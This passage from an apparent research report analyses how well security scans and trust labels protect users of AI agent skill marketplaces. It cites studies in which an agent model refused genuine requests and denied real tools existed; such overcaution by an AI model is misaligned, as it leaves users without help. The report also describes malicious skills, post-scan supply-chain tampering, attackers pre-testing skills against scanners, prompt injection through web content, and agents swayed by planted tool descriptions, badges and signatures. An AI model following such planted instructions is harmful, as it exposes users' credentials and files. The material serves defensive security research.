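This formula assumes that the skills are independent, so that finding one to be malicious would not change the odds for the others. In practice, skills are often related. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious skills in public marketplaces, attributes 54.1% of the activity it observed to a single actor. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) found one party that generated more than 40 malicious skills on the same pattern. The scanner's errors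 are probably related as well, since a scanner that misses one of a set of related skills is likely to miss others like it.

In the extreme case, all 30 skills come from one publisher whose skills are either all malicious or all benign, and the scanner treats them all alike. The chance of having at least one malicious skill is then the same as for a single skill, 0.075%, but a user who has one has 30. The average number of malicious skills per user is about 0.02 in both cases. When skills come from a few publishers, the 2% figure overstates the chance that a user has any malicious skills and doesn't show how many they would have at once.

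A second scanner lowers the risk only if it catches malicious skills that the first one misses. Suppose the marketplace added a second scanner with the same error rates as the first. If the two scanners' mistakes were independent, about one malicious skill in 200 would pass both, and the residual risk would fall to 0.006%. If the second scanner missed exactly the same skills as the first, the risk would stay near 0.08%. Two scanners that rely on similar rules or the same language model are likely to be closer to the second case. Zahn reported in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a malicious copy of a popular skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans. This shows that three scans can all miss the same malicious skill, but a single case doesn't show how much the scanners' mistakes overlap.

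How much residual risk is acceptable depends on what a malicious skill could do. If stolen credentials would cost a company $100,000, a residual risk of 0.075% means an expected loss of $75 per skill, and a risk of 0.93% means $930. A skill that saves an afternoon's work might be worth an expected loss of $75 but probably not $930.

### How many components are malicious to begin with?

The 1% base rate in the example was an assumption. Published estimates range from 0.1% to 20%, mostly because researchers studied different marketplaces at different times and counted different things.

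The lowest figure comes from Etteib and colleagues, who confirmed 131 malicious skills among 134,934, or 0.10%. This is a minimum, because they reviewed only skills that one of their two methods had flagged. Counting offensive security tools and unsettled cases as malicious would raise the share to 0.25%. Their scanner, Locate-and-Judge, found 109 of the 131. If it caught only about half of the malicious skills, as it had in the laboratory, the marketplaces contained about 210, or 0.15%, still excluding the security tools and unsettled cases.

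*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of its collection. Its researchers counted a skill only after confirming its harmful behaviour. Yang and colleagues' stricter definition would lower the share to 0.10%. The scanner in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged 620 of roughly 150,000 skills, and manual review confirmed that 400 of the 620 were malicious, or 0.27% of the collection. The researchers found 262 malicious skills on three marketplaces that already had their own security checks.

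Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security firm Snyk studied 3,984 skills in early February 2026 and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. This too is a minimum, because they did not have time to review every skill their scanner had flagged. However, they counted a malicious skill again whenever someone republished it under another name. They also report that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical issue, but that figure comes from automated findings. Using it as the base rate would mean assuming seven times as many malicious skills as the team confirmed.

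The highest estimates also date from ClawHub's first months. Koi's audit put the share of malicious skills at 12%. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub.

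ClawHub's growth explains part of the gap between these figures and the low ones. If 800 skills were 20% of ClawHub, the marketplace had about 4,000 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues report that it had 18,412 by 9 March. The same 800 skills would have been about 4% of that, even if none had been removed. The early audits covered a small marketplace during an attack, while most of the later studies searched much larger collections from several marketplaces. Rates also vary between marketplaces, which an average doesn't show. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of ClawHub's skills as malicious, compared with 0.08% on LobeHub, another marketplace.

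The table shows what these base rates would mean for the two scanners in the example.

| Base rate | Residual risk, skill-vetter | At least one malicious in 30 | Residual risk, ClawHub's rule engine | At least one malicious in 30 | Share of skill-vetter's flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Etteib and colleagues) | 0.007% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.27% (*MalSkills*) | 0.02% | 0.6% | 0.25% | 7% | 4% |
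| 1% (the example) | 0.075% | 2% | 0.93% | 24% | 13% |
| 1.9% (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) | 0.14% | 4% | 1.8% | 41% | 22% |
| 12% (Koi) | 1.0% | 26% | 11% | 97% | 67% |
| 20% (Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE*) | 1.8% | 43% | 19% | More than 99% | 79% |

If 12% of the skills in a marketplace are malicious, a skill that the better scanner has passed is as risky as an unscanned skill from a marketplace where 1% are malicious. If only 0.1% are malicious, an unscanned skill is about as risky as one that the same scanner has passed in a marketplace where slightly more than 1% are malicious. The same label from the same scanner can therefore represent risks that differ by a factor of more than 200.

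A base rate of 1% is probably too high for a typical skill on a large marketplace today, though it was probably much too low for ClawHub in early February 2026. A marketplace can't estimate its base rate by counting its scanner's flags, because in the example the scanner flags 7.2% of skills when only 1% are malicious. It would do better to have people examine a random sample that includes skills the scanner passed. At a base rate near 0.1%, though, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one malicious skill, so the estimate would be very rough.

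Users also don't pick skills at random. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh and got no critical findings, which suggests that the base rate is lower for popular skills. But they warn that publishers can inflate download counts, and they saw many malicious skills collect significant numbers of downloads before being removed.

### Changes after the scan

All of these calculations assume that the user installs what the scanner examined. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh in which that assumption failed. On 2 July 2026 a GitHub account created an organisation with a name close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's project into it. By 5 July skills.sh was listing the copied skills and counting their installs. The skill files were then still identical to the legitimate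 ones.

On 11 July the account added malicious instructions to the skills. That day one of them was eighth on the marketplace's list of trending skills, and six of them together showed 46,600 installs. They were still trending on 1 August, when Zenity Labs noticed them. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from the researchers. By then the marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installs across the whole family of many related skills. That number counts installs rather than separate people, so nobody knows how many victims there were.

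A scanner that passed these skills on 5 July would have been right, so a lower miss rate would not have helped. For the next three weeks or so, users' protection depended on whether anyone scanned the new files and how quickly the result reached them. In the same month, the account uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Other people spotted the first within two hours and the second within one, while the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. The most likely explanation is that more people and automated systems watch PyPI for malicious uploads.

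Even a few such changes can add more malicious skills than the scanner misses. In the 10,000-skill example, suppose 10 of the 9,276 benign skills that passed later became malicious. The number of malicious skills with a pass would rise from 7 to 17, and the residual risk from 0.075% to 0.18%. Doubling the scanner's miss rate would raise the risk only to 0.15%.

Some marketplaces are more exposed to this than others. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub distributed its own copies of skills, while skills.sh sent users to GitHub for the files. A skill on skills.sh could therefore change without any change to its listing. When the researchers tried to download the listed skills, 21,800 were no longer in the expected repositories.

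Ownership can change as well. The same team found 121 skills in seven abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over. Among the skills with published figures, the median was 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names so that nobody else could claim them.

Withdrawing a label doesn't remove copies that people have already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* noted that people who had installed the skills Zenity Labs found still had to remove them by hand. Marketplaces can also be slow to remove malicious skills. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their report, 8 of the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub.

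A skill's effect can also change while its files stay the same. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of skills on ClawHub, and 21% of the malicious ones they had confirmed, relied on material from outside addresses that could control a running agent. For example, the skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, told agents to regularly check for and download new versions of its instructions. Moltbook's operator could therefore have redirected the agents of its 1.5 million users at any time, though the researchers did not accuse the operator of doing so. A pass for that skill could cover only the instructions in force on the day of the scan.

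Dependencies, the other software a component needs to run, leave a similar gap. Yang and colleagues point out that an installation command alone rarely shows whether a skill is malicious, because that depends on the code it installs. A scanner that ignores such commands leaves the dependencies unchecked, while one that flags them raises false alarms. About 9% of the findings behind the false alarms in the study concerned installers or code from elsewhere, including the official installation command of SDKMAN, a widely used tool for programmers.

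### Harm from components that are not malicious

The residual risk calculated here is the probability that a component is malicious. A component with an honest author can still harm its user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues distinguish malicious skills from vulnerable ones, which an attacker could exploit. They found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills, and 9% of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, read material that strangers can write, such as web pages and forum posts. An attacker who plants instructions in that material may be able to steer the agent without changing the skill.

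The average user is much more likely to have a skill that reads outside material than a malicious one. Someone who picked 30 ClawHub skills at random would have about five that read outside material. With a 1% base rate and the better scanner, the same person would have an average of 0.02 malicious skills. Most of the five will never cause trouble, and reading web pages is often a skill's purpose. But a pass that only means "not malicious" doesn't cover the risk from outside material. Some skill authors also put themselves at risk. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working passwords or access keys in published skills, which anyone who downloaded the skills could have used.

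Combinations of components are even harder to judge, and a pass for each skill doesn't amount to a pass for the agent that uses them all. One skill may read a user's private files, a second may read messages from strangers, and a third may send email. Each can be reasonable on its own, but an agent with all three could follow a stranger's instruction to collect private files and email them out. Thirty skills form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and a marketplace doesn't know which of them a user will install together. Etteib and colleagues judged each skill separately and name this as a limitation of their scanner. It could miss a harmless-looking skill that leads an agent to install a malicious one, unless the wording of the first skill was itself unusual.

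### Attackers who prepare for the scanner

A single miss rate averages over obvious attacks and disguised ones. Of the 131 malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, 49 were barely disguised, and some had words such as "stealer" in their titles. The other 82 looked like ordinary tools. A language model that read each skill in full caught 90% of the obvious ones but only 45% of the disguised ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the sample contains only skills that at least one of the team's methods had flagged. Users are unlikely to install a skill with "stealer" in its title, so the miss rate for disguised skills matters more to them than the average.

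Attackers can also raise the miss rate by testing malicious skills on public scanners before releasing them. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reported in June 2026 that a harmless test skill built by the security firm AIR had passed every scanner the firm tried.

In the 10,000-skill example, suppose that half of the 100 malicious skills came from attackers who had made sure their skills would pass. The scanner would still miss 7% of the others, so about 54 malicious skills would pass. The residual risk would be 0.57%, nearly eight times the original figure. If every attacker did this, all 100 malicious skills would pass, along with the same 9,276 benign ones, and the residual risk would be 1.07%. A skill with the label would then be slightly more likely to be malicious than one picked at random from the marketplace, because the scanner would be removing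 only harmless skills.

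## How do people and agents read these labels, and do labels make them less careful?

Someone who sees "Pass" may install more components, or stop reading them before installing, and either change can cancel the benefit of the scan. The residual risks above assume that labels don't change behavior. In the example marketplace, where 1% of skills are malicious, a pass from skill-vetter cuts the risk per skill to about a thirteenth, so a user would have to install about 13 times as many skills to be as exposed as before. A pass from ClawHub's rule engine alone cuts the risk so little that installing about 7% more skills would cancel the benefit.

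The same reasoning applies to lost caution. Suppose a user would catch half of malicious skills by reading them. If a label leads this user to skip the reading, it must halve the risk to leave them no worse off. A pass from Skill-vetter cuts the risk by much more than half, and a pass from the rule engine cuts it by far less. When a scan detects less, a smaller change in behaviour is enough to make its label harmful.

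### People choosing components

The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), in which Song, Shen and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly students, researchers and developers, to pick servers for a trip-planning agent from a mock marketplace of 13 MCP servers. Four of the servers were malicious, but participants weren't told this. Fifteen people picked at least one malicious server. Participants chose about three servers each, and a random choice of three would include a malicious one 71% of the time, so they did no better than chance. The comparison is rough because not every server suited the task.

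The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked the participants to find them. One person found all four and eight found none. The six people who worked in security found 2.2 on average, and the other 14 found 0.7. This weakens the worry that labels harm ordinary users by making them less careful, because their own reading gives them little protection to begin with. Experts have more to lose by relying on a label, since they catch more on their own.

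In interviews by Song and colleagues, at least 14 of the 20 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances can raise their trust and make them less vigilant. These are self-reports. The researchers did not compare listings with and without badges, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment for skills, plugins or MCP servers.

The same team submitted a harmless test server to three real marketplaces. Its code imitated malicious behaviour, which the team disclosed in the documentation. All three accepted it, and one, Glama, labelled it "safe to use". Sixteen of the 20 participants thought platforms should act as security gatekeepers. Many users may therefore assume that platforms run checks that some were not running.

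### Labels that people misread or overlook

The rest of the evidence about people comes from other kinds of labels. In *Why Trust Seals Don't Work* (Kirlappos, Sasse and Harvey, 2012), 60 experienced online shoppers rated six websites, with and without seals such as VeriSign's, while a device tracked their eyes. Of the shoppers, 38% did not notice any of the seals. Those who did notice a seal rated the site as more trustworthy, and some believed that a seal made any website legitimate. Kirlappos and Sasse (2012) argue in *Security Education against Phishing* that shoppers tempted by a good deal look for signs that a site is trustworthy and pay little attention to warnings. A skill advertised as saving an afternoon's work may tempt people in the same way.

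The padlock in a browser's address bar was much more familiar than any seal. It meant that the connection to a website was encrypted, and was no evidence that the site's owner was honest. *It builds trust with the customers*, by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States about what the padlock meant. They could choose more than one answer. 70% chose a secure connection, 74% chose "the website is secure", and 51% thought it was safe to enter data. Only 11% chose the secure connection alone.

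Each survey participant also saw an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. Of those shown the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with an order, compared with 53% for the settings icon and 50% for no icon. Among people who had mentioned the padlock, those who misunderstood it were more likely to call the shop trustworthy than those who understood it (88% against 75%). The purchases were imaginary, and real shoppers may pay less attention to the icon. But von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords on phishing sites when signs of an encrypted connection were present.

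More detail made some people less cautious. When the researchers showed respondents the panel behind the icon, which confirmed that the connection was secure, those who had noticed the padlock or its absence became more willing to buy. The panel described the connection accurately, but they took it as reassurance about the shop. A longer report behind a marketplace's "Pass" could have the same effect if it covers only what the scanner checked.

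In the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), Google announced that Chrome would drop the padlock. Google had already redesigned the icon in 2016 because many people misunderstood it, according to TechSpot, yet the 11% figure came from research done five years after that redesign. By 2023 the padlock also did little to distinguish one site from another. Only 14% of the top million websites used encrypted connections in 2013, but a decade later more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used them. iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* reported that most phishing sites did too.

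Chrome's other label named the company behind a website. To get an extended-validation certificate, a company had to prove its legal identity, and browsers then showed its name beside the padlock. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) reported a very large field experiment with Chrome users, in which removing the company name left most measures of user behaviour unchanged. Chrome then moved the name into the panel that opens when users click the padlock. The Register (2019) quoted the Chrome security team's conclusion that "users do not appear to make secure choices" when the display changes or disappears. In Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info*, the team acknowledged that no single study proves such displays completely ineffective.

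The company name could protect people only if they noticed when it was missing. The same is true of a publisher's identity on a component marketplace. A copied skill published by a similarly named account will have no label, or a label for the wrong publisher, and the user has to notice the difference.

Labels for connected devices, such as cameras and smart televisions, have had better results. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical devices with different prices, functions and security labels. They were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, except when the label implied weak security. Nothing in their written answers suggested that the labels had given them a false sense of security.

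Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2021) tested more specific statements on 1,371 people in *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?* One statement told buyers whether the manufacturer would sell their data. Statements meant to signal more risk generally made people perceive more risk, but did not always make them less willing to buy. Both studies relied on imagined purchases, as the padlock survey did. The most likely reason for the different results is that a sentence about selling data leaves people less to guess than a picture of a lock.

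### What people infer from a missing warning

A label can also affect how people see components that don't have one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people true and false news headlines. One group saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings made those headlines seem less accurate, but the false headlines without warnings seemed slightly more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings.

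A second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any warnings, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for false headlines without warnings. The researchers also marked some true headlines as true, so that a missing mark no longer suggested that a headline had passed a check. This lowered the figure for unmarked false headlines to 26.9%.

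Other researchers have not always found the effect. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags made the tagged headlines less believable but did not change how people judged untagged ones. The effect seems to depend on how the tags appear and what readers assume about them.

If a scanner checks every skill on a component marketplace and the marketplace marks only those the scanner flags, a missing warning means the same as "Pass". If some skills were never scanned, users who read it that way will underestimate the risk. Suppose skill-vetter had checked only half of the 10,000 skills in the example. About 9,640 skills would carry no warning, and 53 or 54 of them (0.55%) would be malicious. A user who took the missing warning for a pass would assume a risk of 0.075%, about a seventh of the true figure. For the unscanned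 skills, the risk would still be 1%.

Employees could easily make this mistake with Anthropic's scan for Enterprise customers, because they see no message whether a skill passed or was never scanned. ClawHub avoids some of this ambiguity by showing separate "Pending" and "Error" results. Its approach resembles the version of the headline experiment that removed the effect, but nobody has tested it on people choosing components. A marketplace that scans only some of its listings could label the rest "Not scanned".

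### "Light" cigarettes

Cigarette makers used a real measurement to market "light" brands. From 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that smoked every brand the same way, taking one 35-millilitre puff a minute. Manufacturers lowered their results by putting tiny holes in the filters, which let in air and diluted the smoke. Smokers often covered the holes with their lips or fingers. Many also took larger or more frequent puffs to get their usual dose of nicotine, so a person could draw as much tar from a light cigarette as from a regular one.

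The US National Cancer Institute's 2001 review, *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar and Nicotine*, found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design had brought an important reduction in disease. Many smokers had chosen light brands because they thought them safer, and some had switched to them instead of quitting. The measurements were accurate for the smoking machine, but the word "light" led people to expect that they would take in less tar and nicotine too.

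A scanner's verdict can mislead in the same two ways. Publishers can adapt a skill to the test without making it less dangerous, as cigarette manufacturers did with ventilation holes. A "safe" label can also lead users to give their agent access they would otherwise have withheld, which raises the possible damage if the label is wrong. The comparison is limited because nicotine gave smokers a strong physical reason to compensate, and users of agents have nothing like it. The history shows that an accurate test can support a harmful label, but not how often this happens with components.

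US law barred cigarette makers from using the word "light" in 2010, but this was not enough to remove the word's message. The makers relied on pack colours instead, and Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. If a marketplace replaced "SAFE" with a green tick, its users might likewise still believe that the components were safe.

### How repeated warnings lose their effect

Users have to divide their attention between warnings and everything else an agent asks them to approve. An agent may call dozens of tools within minutes, so it can produce more requests in an afternoon than ordinary software does in a month. In Song and colleagues' study, nine of the 20 people said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. Five habitually let their agent run without asking for approval.

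Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that repetition alone was enough to weaken a warning. For three weeks, they recorded how people responded to warnings about risky permissions as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings much less by the end, but the decline was far smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

False warnings, which make up most of the flags in the example marketplace, give people another reason to stop paying attention. A user who overrides several of them will usually come to no harm, and will learn that the next one probably doesn't matter either.

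However, people often heed warnings about serious threats. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty certificates but only a third of Firefox's, which suggests that a warning's wording and design can matter as much as its subject.

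This suggests that a marketplace should save its strongest warning for the few skills it has good reason to consider malicious. It could put weaker findings in a description of what a skill can do, which users can read without having to dismiss a warning. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) proposes showing such a description at installation, along with the evidence for it and the remaining uncertainty. Its researchers have not yet tested the idea on users, and they expect that repeated installation warnings would not be enough on their own.

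### Agents that choose for themselves

Often no person reads the label. Developers typically ask their agent to recommend and install a skill, according to *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, 2026). Yuan tested four language models and eight agents with 15,000 prompts and found that the agents invented a skill's name 37% of the time on average. An agent that recommends a skill whose name it made up cannot have read a label for it.

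Agents can also accept an invented skill when other people vouch for it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) gave two models search results in which three fabricated sources agreed on a skill that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill and gave the command to install it in all 10 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all 10. Claude's refusals may not reflect better judgement, because it also failed to give a useful answer in all 10 cases when the search results were genuine. In eight of those, it denied that OpenClaw, or a way to add skills to it, existed.

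When agents compare real listings, a few words can decide which tool they use. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two identical tools and added a sentence to the description of one. They ran each comparison in both orders, because models tend to prefer the tool listed first. The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original. A model could use both, so its two percentages can add up to more than 100%.

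| Claim added to one tool | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the most effective tool and agents should use it whenever possible | 88% vs 11% | 84% vs 4% | 87% vs 0% |
| It is actively maintained | 88% vs 21% | 69% vs 19% | 84% vs 2% |
| OpenAI trusts it | 62% vs 48% | 45% vs 43% | 76% vs 9% |
| More than 100,000 users trust it | 65% vs 51% | 45% vs 43% | 59% vs 27% |

Nothing in the test supported any of these claims. Saying that OpenAI trusted a tool hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B, but o4-mini used the tool with that endorsement more than eight times as often as the other. How much a publisher gains from the same words can therefore range from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on which model reads them.

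Newer models have the same weakness. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of claiming that well-known software architects vouched for a tool. The claim raised the tool's share of choices by 24 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini and by 7 points with the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, though the 7-point rise could be due to chance. Four kinds of praise together added about 43 points with either model. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, worked no better than a single superlative. Neither Wang nor Faghih and colleagues tested "verified", "official" or "certified", and no published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of using those words in component listings.

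The closest evidence on a badge awarded by the platform comes from online shopping. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop with eight products on a page and assigned the tags "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored" at random. They estimated that "Overall Pick" multiplied the odds of Claude Sonnet 4 picking a product by 2.9 (e^1.06, where 1.06 is the tag's coefficient in their model). The badge would therefore raise a product's chance of being picked from 10% to 24%.

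| Model | Chance without a tag | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The badge was assigned at random, so it was not evidence of quality, but the agents had no way to know that. Depending on the model, a seller could have raised the price of a badged product by 65% to 138% without losing sales. The agents still favored badged products when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page, which is closer to how an agent reads a component marketplace. These models are no longer current, but if newer ones respond similarly, a "verified" badge could double a skill's installations even if the check behind it detects almost nothing.

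Labels can also make agents more cautious. A "Sponsored" label made all three shopping agents less likely to select an item. In an exploratory test by Wang, the label cut the advantage of a tool with a sales-heavy description by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models and barely affected the fifth.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, by Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that compared the scanners, tests a reliability label more directly. They altered web search results to contain wrong answers and measured how often six models repeated them. The models repeated the wrong answer 75.4% of the time without a label and 70.3% of the time with a label rating the result's reliability "Low", and the rate fell in every model. Part of the fall probably came from an instruction to consider the labels, because labels naming the source also lowered the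 rate to about 72%, whether they named Reuters or Reddit. With a "High" label the rate was 74.9%, less than five points above the rate with a "Low" label. Telling the models to verify conflicting results, without any label, worked about as well as the "Low" label and did not reduce accuracy when the results were correct.

### Signatures that agents trust without checking

A cryptographic signature should suit agents better than people, because software can check it exactly. But agents may take proof of who published something as evidence that its contents are true. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested how an agent choosing between software packages responds to a false statement in one of the listings. The agent accepted the statement in all 72 cases. With a valid signature attached, it accepted the statement in 69, and in half of its replies it cited the signature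 as a reason to believe it.

Explicitly presenting each description as the publisher's own words did not help either. The agent named the publisher as the source but still relied on the statement. When the system itself checked whether the publisher was entitled to make that kind of statement, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful manipulations and changed none of 348 honest choices. Among 13 other agents, the rate of acceptance ranged from zero to nearly 100%.

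*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) measured whether proof of a sender's identity and authority helps agents tell true claims from false ones. The proof made Claude 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose a restricted action when the claim was false. The effect was similar when the claim was true, so Claude became more trusting but no more accurate. In a larger test with other cues, a model called Nemotron became less willing to act on both true and false claims.

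Those agents were given the proof, but in ordinary work an agent has to look for it. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) gave coding assistants copies of six research software projects and asked them to install the software. Some copies included a signature, a record of how the software was built, a list of its contents or a statement of the project's official channels. Others had a signature or build record from the wrong issuer, as a forged release would.

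In 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened any of this material only nine times before installing, and they never ran a command to verify it. Whether a signature was valid or forged therefore made no visible difference. Half of the trials required approval before each command. This did not lead to more checking, but a script, not a person, granted every request. Claude Fable 5, the most capable model in a smaller additional test, opened none of the material in 50 trials.

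The assistants in Shan's study had to install a particular project instead of choosing between listings, where a badge would be easier to see. The result is still directly relevant to signed skills such as NVIDIA's, because a signature can't protect a user whose agent never checks it. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the checking. That program could refuse a skill whose signature doesn't match its publisher before the language model reads any of the skill's text.

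## Were websites with security seals safer?

A seal is a small image showing that an outside organisation vouches for a website's privacy practices or security. Shoppers who noticed a seal tended to trust the site more, but researchers found that sites with the best-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Two later studies of seals and certificates based on security scans found that the scans missed many serious flaws.

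### Half a million websites

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied about half a million of the most popular websites. He compared the member lists of two seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave a new email address to each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also used separate virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

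| | Untrustworthy | Trustworthy | Total | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 50 | 874 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 515,309 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 284 | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 | 515,898 | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Like a scanner's pass, a seal is reassuring only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so seeing it should have more than doubled a visitor's estimate of the odds that a site was untrustworthy. Even so, nearly 95% of certified sites were trustworthy.

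Edelman tested whether the kind of site that buys a seal explained the gap. The gap remained when his statistical model allowed for each site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. He then looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, since a simple site with neither has little for SiteAdvisor to fault. Among these sites the gap was still statistically significant, but it was smaller, so complexity explains part of the original difference. His estimates imply that roughly 7% of certified sites in this group were untrustworthy, compared with 5% of the others.

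Edelman also found old TRUSTe member lists in the Internet Archive. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The zero for 1998 is weak evidence, because 28 sites picked at random would have had about an even chance of including no untrustworthy ones. The rise after 2000 is more convincing, but Edelman had no measurements from the earlier years and had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour. The 3.4% is lower than the 5.4% in the table, probably because it covers every member, including those outside the half million popular sites.

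### How a seal attracts the wrong sites

Edelman's explanation was adverse selection, the tendency of less trustworthy parties to seek a label that is easy to get. TRUSTe's entry standards were low. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. Some later rules repeated what US law already required, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. TRUSTe also relied largely on sites' own descriptions of their practices.

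TRUSTe charged the sites it certified up to $7,999 a year. It collected the fee only when it issued a seal, so stricter standards would have cost it money. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* described TRUSTe as a nonprofit, but that status did not remove the incentive to certify sites.

Few sites lost the seal. TRUSTe reported two revocations in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards, and according to its published reports, none of them led it to revoke a seal or to require a member to change its practices or undergo an on-site audit.

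If visitors had noticed all this, they would have ignored the seal and sites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman (2006), in an earlier draft of *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used two simple models to explain why that might not happen. In the first, some visitors always take a seal at face value. A site gains by buying one if

n × π × p × r > c

where n is its number of visitors a year, π its profit per sale, p the share of visitors who take seals at face value, r the increase in those visitors' chance of buying, and c the yearly cost of the seal.

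Suppose a site has 100,000 visitors a year, half of whom take seals at face value, and makes a $10 profit on each sale. If the site is well known and a seal raises those visitors' chance of buying by one percentage point, the site earns an extra $5,000 a year, which is less than TRUSTe's highest fee. If the site is obscure and the seal raises the chance by four points, it earns an extra $20,000. So sites that people already trust have the least reason to buy a seal. Obscure sites have a strong reason whether or not they are honest, and only the issuer's review can stop the dishonest ones from getting a seal.

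In the second model, visitors learn slowly. Suppose the sites with a seal all score at least 0.9 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the issuer then begins to admit any site above 0.3. Visitors rely on the seal as long as they think its worst member scores at least 0.5. In each period they update that belief by averaging it with the true minimum, giving their old belief a weight of ρ. After k periods they believe that the minimum is 0.3 + 0.6 × ρ^k. They keep relying on the seal for ten periods after the standard falls if ρ is 0.9, but for only one if ρ is 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the formula is Edelman's. In the meantime, the issuer collects fees from sites that benefit from the reputation of earlier members.

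### A stricter seal with few members

Charging websites for a seal does not necessarily make it unreliable. BBBOnLine's privacy seal cost up to $7,000 a year, yet only 3 of the 287 members in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected from the average for other sites. The seal differed from others mainly in its review, which required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that handles complaints about companies, and to have a satisfactory record of dealing with complaints.

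That advantage was not statistically significant. If BBBOnLine's members had been no better than other sites, chance would have produced three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. In the tables of Edelman's draft, the seal was associated with lower trustworthiness among sites with forms or downloads, but that result was not significant either. The data support the claim that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's clear failure, but they don't establish that its members were safer than average.

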